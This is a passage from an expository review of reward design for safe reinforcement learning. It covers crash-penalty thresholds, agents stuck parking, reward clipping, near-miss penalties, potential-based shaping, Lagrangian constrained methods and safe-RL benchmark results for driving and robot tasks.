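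The 2023 experiments suggest that estimating the penalty this way can work. In the lava world described earlier, the agent's estimate rose as the researchers made its movements more random. They then used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, to train a robot to reach a goal without touching hazards, ending the episode if it touched one. A standard algorithm earned high returns but often hit hazards, and so did two algorithms that limit the number of violations, even with the limit set to zero. Their short episodes suggest that they had learned to collect rewards quickly on risky routes. The agent with the learned penalty failed far less often but earned less, because the reward for moving towards the goal favours direct routes.

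The method did worse in the original version of the task, where the robot can touch a hazard and carry on. Its agent still had fewer violations than the others but had trouble combining safety with high reward. The theory doesn't cover this case because it assumes that every unsafe state ends the episode.

### Unavoidable risk and imperfect learners

If every way of driving carries some risk, a very large penalty discourages even careful driving. As K grows, progress matters less, until policies rank almost entirely by how rarely they crash and a parked car comes first. The best safe policy in the theorem of Massiani and colleagues may therefore be to stay parked.

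Sometimes no action is safe, not even standing still. Massiani and colleagues say their definition of safety is unsuitable when disturbances leave no state in which failure is certainly avoidable, and they expect penalties to do harm in that case. *The Weakest Link* (2026) describes an extreme case from the training of language models, in which the penalty for breaking a limit grows towards infinity. If no policy can stay within the limit, every policy's return falls towards minus infinity, and the returns can't be used to tell a good policy from a bad one.

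Calculating a sufficient penalty also requires facts that designers rarely have, because H, the diameter and the controllability all depend on the dynamics. When the dynamics are uncertain, *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes the requirement by accepting a state if some policy can stay safe for a fixed number of steps with probability at least 1 − δ. This condition is easier to check, but it doesn't count failures after the last step.

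*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, avoids the penalty altogether. A filter replaces any action that would take the agent past the point of no return, and the reward function deals only with the task. The paper proves that an agent trained this way can match the best safe policy, and it reports no violations in simulated tests. But the proof assumes a perfect filter, and building one requires knowing exactly where the points of no return are.

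Finally, the theorems describe optimal policies, and trained agents are not optimal. In the deterministic bound, a penalty that exceeds the threshold K* makes the safe action better by at least

$$\gamma^{H}(K-K^*)$$

At γ = 0.99 and H = 500, a penalty 100 points above the threshold guarantees a lead of only 0.66 points at the moment of decision. An agent whose estimates are off by a point could still choose the fatal action. A larger penalty widens the lead, but it may also make the estimates harder to learn. Neural networks add to the difficulty because changing the estimate for a doomed state can also change the estimates for nearby safe states. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety for such agents.

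## Training an agent under a heavy penalty

The strongest argument for light penalties is that a heavy one can produce a car that never leaves its parking space, even if the penalty meets every condition in the theorems. Early in training, the agent steers almost at random and crashes on most trips. A heavy penalty correctly ranks parking above driving this badly, so the agent may settle for parking before it has learned to drive.

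### Why a beginner parks

In the earlier example, a full trip earns 100 points and crashes happen halfway. A driver that crashes on a fraction q of its trips earns more on average than a parked car only if the crash penalty K is below 100(1/q − 1/2). This limit falls as q rises, so a driver that crashes more often needs a lighter penalty to earn more than a parked car.

| Crash rate per trip | Penalty K below which driving beats parking |
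|---|---|
| 90% | 61 |
| 50% | 150 |
| 10% | 950 |
| 1% | 9,950 |
| 0.01% | 999,950 |

A designer who will accept at most one crash in 10,000 trips needs the last penalty, which is about 16,000 times the largest penalty the 90% driver can tolerate. Under it, the 90% driver's average return is about −900,000, while a parked car's is 0.

The agent can raise its return by driving better or by driving less. Driving less is much easier to learn, because stopping takes one simple action and getting through traffic takes a long run of good ones. Most learning algorithms make small changes to the policy and keep the ones that raise the return. Once the car has learned to park, a small change that makes it drive also makes it crash, so the algorithm reverses it. A safe full trip would earn 100 points, but the algorithm would have to go through many worse policies to reach one that completes it. Researchers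 call a policy like parking a local optimum. A parked car also gets no experience of traffic, so longer training may not help.

Under a light penalty the car at least drives, so it collects the data it needs to improve. It won't necessarily become reckless, since the cars that Zhu and colleagues trained did not.

### Cars that barely move

In *DriveMind*, Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2025) trained cars in the CARLA simulator under 15 reward designs, for a million steps each. Two of the designs only deducted points for collisions. Cars trained under those two averaged 0.37 and 0.43 km/h, covered 5 and 15 metres per episode, and never completed a trip successfully. Cars trained under the best design averaged 19.4 km/h and succeeded on 97% of trips.

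The result is weaker evidence for the argument than it looks. If moving earns nothing, the cars had no better policy to learn than parking, and a perfect learner would also park, whether the penalty was 1 point or a million.

A third car in the same comparison may be a better example of the trap. Its reward function rewarded progress and overtaking as well as safety, yet the car averaged 1.25 km/h and completed about 1% of its routes. Wasif and colleagues describe it as driving aggressively, which is hard to reconcile with that speed. Ordinary learning failures could also explain the low speed. A cleaner experiment would hold the progress reward fixed, raise only the penalty, and check whether a safer and faster policy existed that the agent had failed to find.

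In practice, designers who encounter timid agents tend to increase the reward for speed. Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) describe several attempts at a highway driving reward in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A large reward for speed produced a car that only accelerated and soon crashed. A reward for every second of forward motion produced a car that avoided collisions but drove too conservatively for their purposes. They settled on 0.5 points per step for accelerating or holding top speed, 0.3 for keeping to the right-hand lane, and −1 for a collision. Two steps of fast driving in the right-hand lane therefore earn 1.6 points, more than a collision deducts.

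A heavy penalty can trap an agent into doing nothing only if doing nothing is an option. An early experiment at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen trained agents to balance a simulated bicycle, and the only feedback was a punishment for falling over. An agent fell about 500 times on average before it could balance for 1,000 seconds, according to *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), a Danish article on teaching a computer to cycle. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride covered seven metres. The agent could choose only how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean, so it could not refuse to ride and kept falling until it learned. A designer can copy this by removing the option of parking for part of the training, but the agent will then crash many more times, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road.

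### One very large number

A heavy penalty also causes problems in the learning algorithm. Many algorithms train a neural network to estimate the return the agent can expect from each situation, then use those estimates to improve the policy. SAC, the algorithm Wasif and colleagues used, adjusts its network to reduce the squared error of each estimate, so the adjustment is proportional to the error.

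Suppose an ordinary step produces an error of about 1 point and an unexpected crash produces an error of a million. The network learns from batches of 256 steps. In a batch with one crash, the crash contributes about 1,000,000/256 ≈ 3,900 to the average error, and the other 255 steps together contribute at most about 1. The update therefore adjusts the network almost entirely to fit the crash. The same network also produces the estimates for ordinary driving, so those estimates change too, in more or less arbitrary directions.

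The usual defences only partly help. Programmers often cap the size of an adjustment, but the cap doesn't change its direction, so the 255 ordinary steps still have almost no influence on it. Adam, a popular method for making the adjustments, divides each one by a running measure of how large recent ones were. With its standard settings, one adjustment of 3,900 would inflate that measure so much that it would take nearly 10,000 further updates for ordinary adjustments of about 1 to regain their normal effect.

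Dividing every reward by a million doesn't solve the problem either. It shrinks the crash penalty to −1, but a metre of progress then earns only a millionth of a point, which is far smaller than the network's typical error. The problem comes from the ratio between the two rewards, which the designer wanted and which scaling doesn't change.

Clipping rewards changes the ratio between them and can undo a heavy penalty without warning. Some training programs limit every reward to the range from −1 to 1, a practice that DeepMind's early Atari-playing agents made common, so that the same training settings work for games with very different scores. A penalty of 1,000,000 for hitting a pedestrian then becomes 1, the same as the penalty for touching a lane marking.

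Consider a car that earns 1 point per metre and crashes after 50 metres. With K = 1,000,000, its written return is −999,950. After clipping it is 50 − 1 = 49, well above the parked car's 0. The designer may have checked the penalty carefully on paper, but the agent trained on a different reward function that fails the parked-car test. The tests should therefore use the rewards that reach the algorithm, after any clipping or rescaling. (The clipping in PPO, another common algorithm, is unrelated. It limits how far one update can change the policy.)

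### Too few crashes to learn from

An agent crashes too much early in training, but once it drives well, it crashes too rarely for the algorithm to learn from its crashes. If a policy crashes on average once in 10,000 trips, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 trips will contain no crash. Telling this policy apart from one that crashes twice as often takes roughly 120,000 trips with each.

A heavy penalty also makes the average return very hard to measure. If K = 999,950 and the agent crashes once in 10,000 trips, nearly every trip returns 100 points, but a crash returns about −1,000,000. The standard deviation is 10,000 points, so estimating the average to within about 10 points takes around a million trips, compared with about 150 when the penalty is 200 and the crash rate is 40%.

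Some algorithms store recent steps and learn from random samples of them. Wasif and colleagues used a store of 100,000 steps, which holds 100 trips if each trip lasts 1,000 steps. If the driver crashes once in 10,000 trips, the store has only a 1% chance of containing a crash. In the long gaps between crashes, the network's estimates of dangerous situations can drift as it trains on other situations.

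A simulator can present dangerous situations more often than real roads do. Srinivasan and colleagues trained a surrounding vehicle to make the learning car crash without crashing itself, and then retrained the car among such vehicles. In 100 test runs on a highway with hostile traffic, the retrained car earned more reward on average and lasted longer. But if a simulator presents a dangerous situation 100 times as often as it occurs in reality, the resulting crashes count 100 times as much in the average return. Unless the designer corrects for this, a penalty that suits real traffic will be far too heavy in training, and the car may learn to stay parked.

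### The task's reward and the learner's skill

Knox and colleagues accept that a heavy penalty can leave an agent stuck, but they don't think this justifies a lenient reward function. How heavy a penalty an agent can learn under depends on how well it currently drives. But the reward function is supposed to define the task, including how bad it is to hit a pedestrian, and that doesn't change as the agent improves.

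They would first set the true penalty according to the risk that people would accept in the real world. They would treat any leniency as a temporary training aid and record it separately from the true penalty.

One such aid is a good starting policy. Sutton and Barto advise designers to put knowledge about how to behave into the initial policy or the initial value estimates instead of the reward. For example, a car could first learn to imitate recorded human driving. If it then crashes on 5% of its trips, it can be trained with a penalty of up to 1,950 in the running example, against 61 for the beginner. That is still about 500 times too low for a target of one crash in 10,000 trips. A good starting policy therefore has to be combined with another aid, unless it is already nearly as safe as the finished car must be.

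The second aid, which Knox and colleagues propose but do not test, is a collision penalty that starts small and rises to its true value during training. A designer could use the table to decide how fast to raise it, by measuring the car's crash rate from time to time and keeping the penalty a little below the limit for that rate. Driving would then always beat parking, and each tenfold fall in the crash rate would allow a roughly tenfold rise in the penalty. The last stages would be slow, because confirming a crash rate of one in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of trips.

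Once the weight reaches its true value, the reward function ranks policies as the designer intended. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes PIES, an algorithm by Behboudian and colleagues that relies on the same principle. PIES adds shaping rewards early in training and shrinks them so that, by the end, they no longer affect which policy is optimal.

That guarantee covers the ranking of policies, but a learner may still fail to learn the highest-ranked one. A car that learned to drive fast under the light penalty has to unlearn the habit under the heavy one, so training must continue well after the weight stops rising. If training stops too early, the car will drive as if the penalty were lighter than the designer chose. An algorithm that learns from stored steps must also recalculate their rewards whenever the weight changes, or it will keep learning from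 the old penalty.

### Penalties for near misses

Graded penalties for near misses deal more directly with the shortage of crashes to learn from. A penalty applied only on impact gives the agent no information from the many trips where it nearly crashed. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty that grows as the car gets dangerously close to something.

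They draw two safety zones around each vehicle or obstacle. One has a fixed size, and the other depends on speed. For a stationary obstacle, the second zone extends to the car's worst-case stopping distance, which assumes that the car accelerates for a reaction time of 0.3 seconds before braking. At the car's top speed of 6 metres per second, their formulas give about 9.7 metres. The penalty therefore begins near the last point at which the car may still be able to avoid a collision. For vehicles on crossing paths, the speed-dependent penalty is based on the time left before a collision. It is zero at seven seconds or more and reaches its maximum at 0.7 seconds.

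The researchers trained cars in CARLA to cross intersections without traffic lights and tested them on intersections they hadn't seen. The results below compare the full reward with the same reward without the near-miss penalties. Traffic is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum.

| Traffic | Near-miss penalties | Arrived | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
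| 50% | no | 64.0% | 35.5% | 0.2% |
| 50% | yes | 73.1% | 19.6% | 7.3% |
| 75% | no | 45.5% | 53.9% | 0.1% |
| 75% | yes | 60.6% | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| 100% | no | 36.3% | 62.7% | 0.0% |
| 100% | yes | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% |

The collision rate fell by an average of 21 percentage points, which the paper reports as 21%, though it is about 42% of the original rate. However, more cars left the road, which cancelled between 38% and 54% of the gain. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off, but the cars may just have learned to swerve.

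The cars kept moving under the extra penalties. None ran out of time, and in the lightest traffic they drove slightly faster than before. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to penalise danger without making the car stand still. But the experiment didn't include a truly heavy crash penalty, so it doesn't show that near-miss penalties make one workable. A collision lost 25 to 50 points, depending on speed, while progress earned up to 1 point per step. The researchers also kept the weight on progress high, because they expected a car with too little reward for progress to stay put. The cars also collided on a fifth of their trips, which is far too often for use on a road.

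Near-miss penalties can also change which policy is best. A car might stay behind a parked van even when there is enough room to pass, because every step beside the van loses points. Whether that is a fault depends on whether people mind close passes even when nothing is hit, as a cyclist probably would.

A penalty applied at every step can also restore the incentive to end an episode early. Abouelazm and colleagues left out a penalty for running out of time so that cars would still wait. But their reward deducts points for driving below the desired speed, and a stationary car loses 0.125 points per step. After 200 steps, a blocked car has lost 25 points, as many as it would lose by rolling into the obstacle at almost no speed. Discounting with γ = 0.99 would cap the loss from waiting at 12.5 points and remove the incentive.

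### Progress payments that cancel out

The training aids so far concern the penalty. Designers can also change how they reward progress, so that a crash no longer leaves the agent with a net reward. The idea grew out of failures such as one reported by Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They trained an agent to ride another simulated bicycle to a goal, at first rewarding it for riding towards the goal without punishing it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it collected reward on the half of each lap that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

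Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that several well-known bugs of this kind come from the form of the extra reward, and found a form that avoids them. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which says roughly how promising the state is. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

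The agent gains points when the potential rises and loses them when it falls. Klassen (2016) gives an example in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a talk on the paper. A bicycle loses 1 point per move and gets 100 at the goal. Moving forward and then back loses 2 points. With a bonus of 3 for each move forward, the same loop gains 1 point, so the bicycle does best to loop forever. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each move forward, the bicycle gains 3 going forward and loses 3 coming back, so the loop again loses 2 points.

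The same cancellation happens over a whole trip. Each state along the way appears twice in the sum, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives there and once with a minus sign when it leaves. Everything cancels except the two ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes the result for an episode of N steps as

$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^{N}\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

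where U is the return without shaping. The potential of the starting state, Φ(s₀), is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't affect the choice of policy. The potential of the last state, Φ(s_N), can. If the designer sets it to zero wherever an episode ends, shaping changes every policy's return from a given start by the same amount, and the ranking stays as it was.

### A crash that takes back the progress

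For example, an agent might drive a 100-metre route, with γ = 1 and a potential equal to the number of metres driven. The task reward is 100 points for arriving and −K for crashing. Shaping adds 1 point per metre. When the trip ends, the potential drops to zero, so the final shaping term subtracts all the points that shaping has added.

| How the trip ends | Paid for progress | Taken back at the end | Task reward | Return |
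|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives | +100 | −100 | +100 | 100 |
| Crashes at 50 metres | +50 | −50 | −K | −K |
| Stops at 50 metres until time runs out | +50 | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| Never leaves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A car that crashes at 50 metres loses the 50 points it earned, leaving only the true penalty, K. It therefore scores below the parked car for any K above zero. With an ordinary progress reward of 1 point per metre, K would have to exceed 50 for the crashed car to score lower.

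If the designer forgets the refund, the original fault returns. With K = 10, the crashed car keeps its 50 points and ends with 40, while the parked car has 0. The mistake is easy to make because a natural choice of potential, such as distance along the route, is not zero where the car crashed. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the refund is needed because shaping normally removes each potential on the next move, and there is no next move after the last one.

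Grześ demonstrates the error with a choice between two endings. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second. With the potentials left in place, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent chooses the first whenever γ is above about 0.1. (With only one possible ending the mistake can be harmless. Klassen's diagram gives the goal a potential of 9, and every completed ride receives it.)

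Giving no shaping reward on the final move is not enough either. Grześ suggested this in earlier work and corrected it in 2017. A car that receives no shaping reward on impact still keeps the 50 points it collected before, so the final reward has to subtract them.

When the time limit is a real part of the task, its final state should have zero potential too, as in the third row of the table. But if the algorithm treats the time limit as a truncation, it adds an estimate of the value of the remaining steps, which already subtracts the state's potential. The state should then keep its normal potential, because setting it to zero would subtract that potential twice.

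The shaping formula must also use the same γ as the learning algorithm. Suppose a designer gives 1 point per metre and takes back 50 at the crash, as in the table, but the algorithm discounts with γ = 0.99 at one metre per step. At the start of the trip, the points for progress are then worth 39.5 and the later deduction only 30.3, so parking is again worse than crashing unless K exceeds about 15. With the correct formula, a car that stands still at 50 metres loses half a point per step, which gradually takes back the points it received for progress.

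Researchers sometimes choose not to cancel the shaping reward at the end of an episode. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps non-zero potentials at the end of episodes to speed up learning, even though this may change the optimal policy. That may be a reasonable trade-off in a task where the worst outcome is failing to reach a goal. But if an episode can end in a catastrophe, the agent keeps the reward for the progress it made beforehand.

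Many driving researchers seem not to have considered whether reward shaping changes the optimal policy. Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 driving papers and judged that 13 used some form of shaping. They studied eight of those 13 closely, and none of the eight discussed that question or separated the shaping from the true reward.

### What the refund leaves unsolved

With the refund, crashing scores lower than staying parked, but the penalty can still be too light. In the 100-metre example, driving with crash probability q and penalty K scores the same on average as parking when (1 − q) × 100 = qK. With K = 10, the break-even crash rate is 100/110, or 91%. Lowering that rate to one crash in 10,000 trips requires a penalty of 999,900, almost the same as before. A designer who uses potential-based shaping still has to choose K deliberately, because passing the parked-car test doesn't show that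 the penalty is large enough.

Shaping also doesn't remove the incentive to park, because it preserves the ranking of all policies, and that ranking puts parking above a beginner's driving. It does give the agent feedback on every metre instead of only at the end, which can help it learn to drive before it learns to stop. How much this helps varies. In a test on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based rewards sped up learning only marginally, though they were less sensitive to how the designer scaled them.

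Potential-based shaping is closely linked to the advice about good starting points. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that for several standard algorithms, adding potential-based rewards has the same effect on learning as using the potentials as initial value estimates. This kind of shaping is therefore a way to give the agent a better first guess. A bad guess may waste a lot of training time, but it doesn't change which policy is optimal. The guess can also change during training, according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026).

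The best guess is the true value of each state under the optimal policy, as Klassen notes, because the agent would then have almost nothing left to learn. For a car, that value depends on danger as well as distance. A good potential should therefore fall as the car approaches an obstacle, which turns the near-miss penalty into a form that doesn't change the optimal policy. A car that gets too close might lose 5 points and regain them when it backs off. If it crashes instead, the potential returns to zero and the car also regains the 5 points, so the whole penalty for the crash still has to come from K.

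## Safety as a limit instead of a term in the sum

With the reward functions described so far, a designer who will accept at most one crash in 10,000 trips has to convert that limit into a penalty, which is 999,950 points in the running example. The designer can instead give the limit directly to the training algorithm, which then searches for the policy that makes the most progress without exceeding it. The most common algorithms for this still use a penalty internally, but they adjust it during training according to how often the agent crashes.

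### The constrained problem

Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process, and the standard reference is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. According to Routledge, which publishes the book, it considers a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a cost function beside the reward function. It gives a second number after each step, for example 1 at the moment of a crash and 0 otherwise. The problem is then

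$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_r$ is the expected return, $J_c$ is the expected total cost per trip and d is the limit. If a crash ends the trip, the undiscounted $J_c$ is simply the probability of crashing, so d = 0.0001 means one crash in 10,000 trips.

Suppose an agent can choose among three policies. The table compares their average scores under a light and a heavy penalty.

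| Policy | Progress reward per trip | Crash rate per trip | Score at K = 200 | Score at K = 2,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.8 | −1,900 |
| Careful | 90 | 1 in 20,000 | 89.99 | −10 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fast policy scores highest under the light penalty, and the parked car scores highest under the heavy one. A limit of one crash in 10,000 trips rules out the fast policy, and the careful policy then ranks first because it makes more progress than the parked car. The careful policy would also score highest under any penalty between about 10,500 and 1.8 million, but the designer would need to know the crash rates of all three policies to work out that range.

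A designer can also set several limits, such as a stricter one for hitting pedestrians than for hitting parked cars.

### How the Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty

The usual way to solve such a problem is the Lagrangian method, which combines reward and cost into one score:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

The multiplier λ is the penalty for one unit of cost. If a crash costs 1 unit, λ plays exactly the role of K. The algorithm runs the current policy for a batch of trips, measures the average cost, changes λ, and then improves the policy slightly under the new λ. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a page from the manual of a software library, gives the rule for changing λ:

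$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\bigr)$$

The multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it, but never drops below zero. The learning rate η sets the size of each change.

*Lagrangian Methods*, from the manual for another library, SafePO, suggests typical numbers. The limit is 25, the multiplier starts at 0.001, η is 0.035 and the first measured cost is 50. The multiplier therefore first rises by 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.875. The later costs in this table are illustrative.

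| Update | Measured cost | Excess over the limit | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 0.876 |
| 2 | 35 | 10 | 1.226 |
| 3 | 20 | −5 | 1.051 |
| 4 | 26 | 1 | 1.086 |
| 5 | 25 | 0 | 1.086 |

SafePO's code estimates how much each action adds to the reward and to the cost, compared with what the policy usually does. It then subtracts λ times the added cost from the added reward and divides the result by 1 + λ. An action that adds 2 points of reward and 1 unit of cost scores about 2 before the first update and (2 − 1.226)/2.226 ≈ 0.35 after the second, when λ is 1.226. If λ rose above 2, the score would turn negative and training would make the action rarer. The division keeps a large λ from causing very large adjustments to the network, but the reward then has very little influence on those adjustments.

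Because λ starts near zero, the method resembles the rising penalty that Knox and colleagues proposed to help agents early in training, but here the measured failures determine how fast λ rises.

The method still needs tuning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for breaking the limit, and warns that the policy will exceed the limit if the penalty adjusts too slowly. According to OmniSafe, a high starting value or learning rate for the multiplier may lead to a low reward. The right learning rate also depends on the units in which the limit is measured. In the three-policy example, the fast policy exceeds the limit by only 0.0009 crashes per trip. At a learning rate of η = 0.035, the multiplier would need more than 300 million updates to reach the 10,500 points at which the careful policy becomes better.

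The multiplier can also overshoot because it adds up past excesses. After a long period over the limit, it may be much too high, which makes the agent overcautious. The multiplier then slowly falls, and the agent starts breaking the limit again. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reduced these swings with a technique from control engineering. Its multiplier also responds to the current excess and to how fast the cost is changing, so it can start to fall before the accumulated excess has disappeared.

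*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a related source of instability. For a fixed policy, the score L changes linearly with λ, so the exact best response for the multiplier jumps from zero when the cost is under the limit to the largest permitted value when it is over. The paper replaces the straight line with a curve so that the multiplier changes gradually. The resulting policies met their average-cost limits in all six test settings.

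### The case against fixed penalties

In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that a fixed penalty is often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. They write about deep learning in general, where training minimises a loss instead of maximising a reward.

They argue that there may be no fixed weight that leads to the solution the designer wants. Their example has a single setting x between 0 and π/2. The loss is cos x and the harm is sin x, so raising x reduces the loss but increases the harm. If the limit on harm is 0.5, the best permitted setting is x = π/6, where the loss is 0.866.

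A fixed weight c turns this into the problem of minimising

$$\cos x + c \sin x$$

The curve is an arch, so its lowest point is always at one end. The total is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If the weight c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where the harm is 1, twice the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where there is no harm but the loss is at its highest. No weight puts the minimum at the desired solution, x = π/6. The standard formula for the multiplier gives c = 0.577 at that solution, but with that weight the total is highest at π/6, where it is 1.155.

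A Lagrangian method with a damped multiplier found the right setting at every limit that Ramirez and colleagues tried. Without the damping, the method doesn't converge on this problem.

They also argue that a weight doesn't specify the level of harm the designer wants, so the designer has to train a model, measure the harm, change the weight and train again. In one of their experiments, half of a neural network's connections had to be set to zero. Finding a suitable penalty took seven full training runs, whereas earlier work had shown that a constrained method could do it in one.

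Another experiment required a classifier's average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. It tested 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. With the same 20 values as learning rates, the Lagrangian method reached 70% in 15 cases. Its accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the penalty that came closest to the target. The paper acknowledges that a finer search might have found a good penalty weight between 1 and 2.15, but the designer would still have had to run that search. The Lagrangian method added about 5% to the time of a training run in this experiment and under 2% in the other.

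Their remaining argument is that limits improve accountability. Lowering a penalty relaxes the safety requirement, but it can look like routine tuning. If a driving team cuts its collision penalty from 1,000 to 500, a reader of the final paper may notice nothing unusual. But if the team raises the permitted crash rate from one in 10,000 trips to one in 5,000, anyone can see that the standard has changed. This argument seems strong in driving research, where trial-and-error tuning is common.

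Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit preferences, such as a smoother ride, and that moderate tuning is often good enough. They also concede that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and that a model that stays within a limit on its training data can still break it in use. Their experiments are small and don't involve reinforcement learning, so the results are better evidence for the general argument than for any claim about driving.

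Ray, Achiam and Amodei make a similar case for agents that learn by trial and error in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They add that a rule such as "do not strike a human" applies whatever the robot's task is, so a cost function may be easier to reuse than a reward function. But a designer can get a cost function wrong too. If it leaves out cyclists, a strict limit on cost won't protect them. Ray and colleagues respond that designers can learn cost functions from human feedback, as they already do with reward functions.

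### When a penalty is enough

The theorem of Massiani and colleagues described earlier applies when the designer permits no failures and the agent can avoid them. In that case, a large enough fixed penalty solves the constrained problem.

If the designer permits a small risk, even the right penalty may not be enough. Massiani and colleagues show this with an agent that chooses once between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action earns nothing, while the risky action earns 1 point but always leads to failure. The penalty p arrives one step after the failure. The discount factor is 0.1, and the discounted risk of failure may be at most 0.01.

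Let θ be the probability that the agent takes the risky action. In their calculation, the reward and the failure are each discounted once, so both the expected reward and the risk are 0.1θ. The limit therefore allows θ to be at most 0.1, and the best permitted policy takes the risky action exactly one time in ten. The penalty is discounted twice, so the penalised score is

$$0.1\,\theta - 0.01\,p\,\theta = 0.1\,\theta\,(1 - 0.1\,p)$$

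If p is less than 10, the score is highest at θ = 1, so the agent always takes the risky action and its risk is ten times the limit. If p is more than 10, the agent never takes it and earns nothing. At p = 10, the score is zero for every θ, so every policy is optimal, including the best permitted one and the one that always takes the risky action. The critical penalty doesn't depend on the limit, so it stays at 10 even if the designer tightens the limit from 0.01 to 0.001.

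The cosine example has the same structure once random choices are allowed. An agent that picks x = 0 half the time and x = π/2 the other half has an average harm of 0.5 and an average loss of 0.5, which is lower than the loss of 0.866 at π/6. With c = 1 this mixture is optimal, but always picking π/2 is also optimal.

The Lagrangian method doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose it adjusts p in the two-action example with η = 10, and the agent always learns the best policy for the current penalty. At p = 9.9 the agent always takes the risky action, so the penalty rises by 10 × (0.1 − 0.01) = 0.9, to 10.8. The agent then takes the safe action, and the penalty falls by 0.1 per update until it reaches 9.9 and the cycle repeats. One policy in ten takes the risky action, so the average risk over the cycle is exactly the permitted 0.01, but a designer who stops training at the wrong moment gets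 a policy with ten times that risk. Real agents learn more gradually, so they may settle on a policy in between, but the designer still has to test the final policy instead of relying on the average over training.

Random choice is part of the correct solution here, because the best permitted policy has to take the risky action sometimes. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* showed in 1989 that, for a broad class of problems with finitely many states and actions and limits on long-run average costs, some optimal policy chooses at random in no more states than there are limits. If the only limit is on crashes, the policy needs to choose at random in at most one state. Many people would still object to a car that meets its safety limit by driving recklessly on a random tenth of its trips.

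### From Safety Gym to current benchmarks

OpenAI released a set of simulated robot tasks in November 2019 to measure progress on constrained learning. *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement, expressed hope for algorithms that are safe even while learning, like a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. Robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while staying away from hazards. Each unsafe step counted as 1, and the total was supposed to average 25 or less per 1,000-step episode.

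Ray and colleagues compared several algorithms on 18 of these tasks, using PPO, which ignored the costs, as the baseline. A Lagrangian version of PPO cut the excess over the cost limit to 2.6% of PPO's, but earned only 24% of PPO's reward. CPO, another constrained algorithm, earned 78% of PPO's reward but had 59% of its excess cost. On the four-legged robot, the Lagrangian version of PPO earned essentially no reward. The researchers tuned the algorithms by hand and trained each one only three times per task, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern.

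In *CRAX*, a more recent comparison, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained seven safe-learning methods and ordinary PPO on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Each run lasted 500 million steps, and there were usually ten runs per task. They again set the limit at 25 and called a policy safe if its average cost was below that. The winner on each task was the method that earned the most reward among those with safe policies.

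| Method | Treatment of cost | Tasks won (of 24) | Tasks safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPOCost | subtracts it from the reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPOLag | Lagrangian method | 2 | 96% |
| PPOPID | Lagrangian method with damping | 1 | 79% |
| PPOSauté | shows the agent its remaining budget | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | raises the penalty when over the limit | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | restricts each change to the policy | 6 | 83% |
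| CRPO | switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 3 | 58% |

The comparison between PPOCost and PPOLag is the most relevant to fixed penalties. Both were safe on 88% of the easiest tasks, but PPOCost was safe on only 25% of the hardest, while PPOLag was safe on every task above the easiest level. This fits the claim that a fixed weight that works on one task may fail on another, though only one fixed weight was tested, and a heavier one might have been safer. PPOLag also tended to earn low rewards, and no method was best at both safety and reward.

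Li and Okhrin enforced their risk limit with a Lagrangian method. In their driving results, described earlier, this method was also safer than a fixed deduction from the reward.

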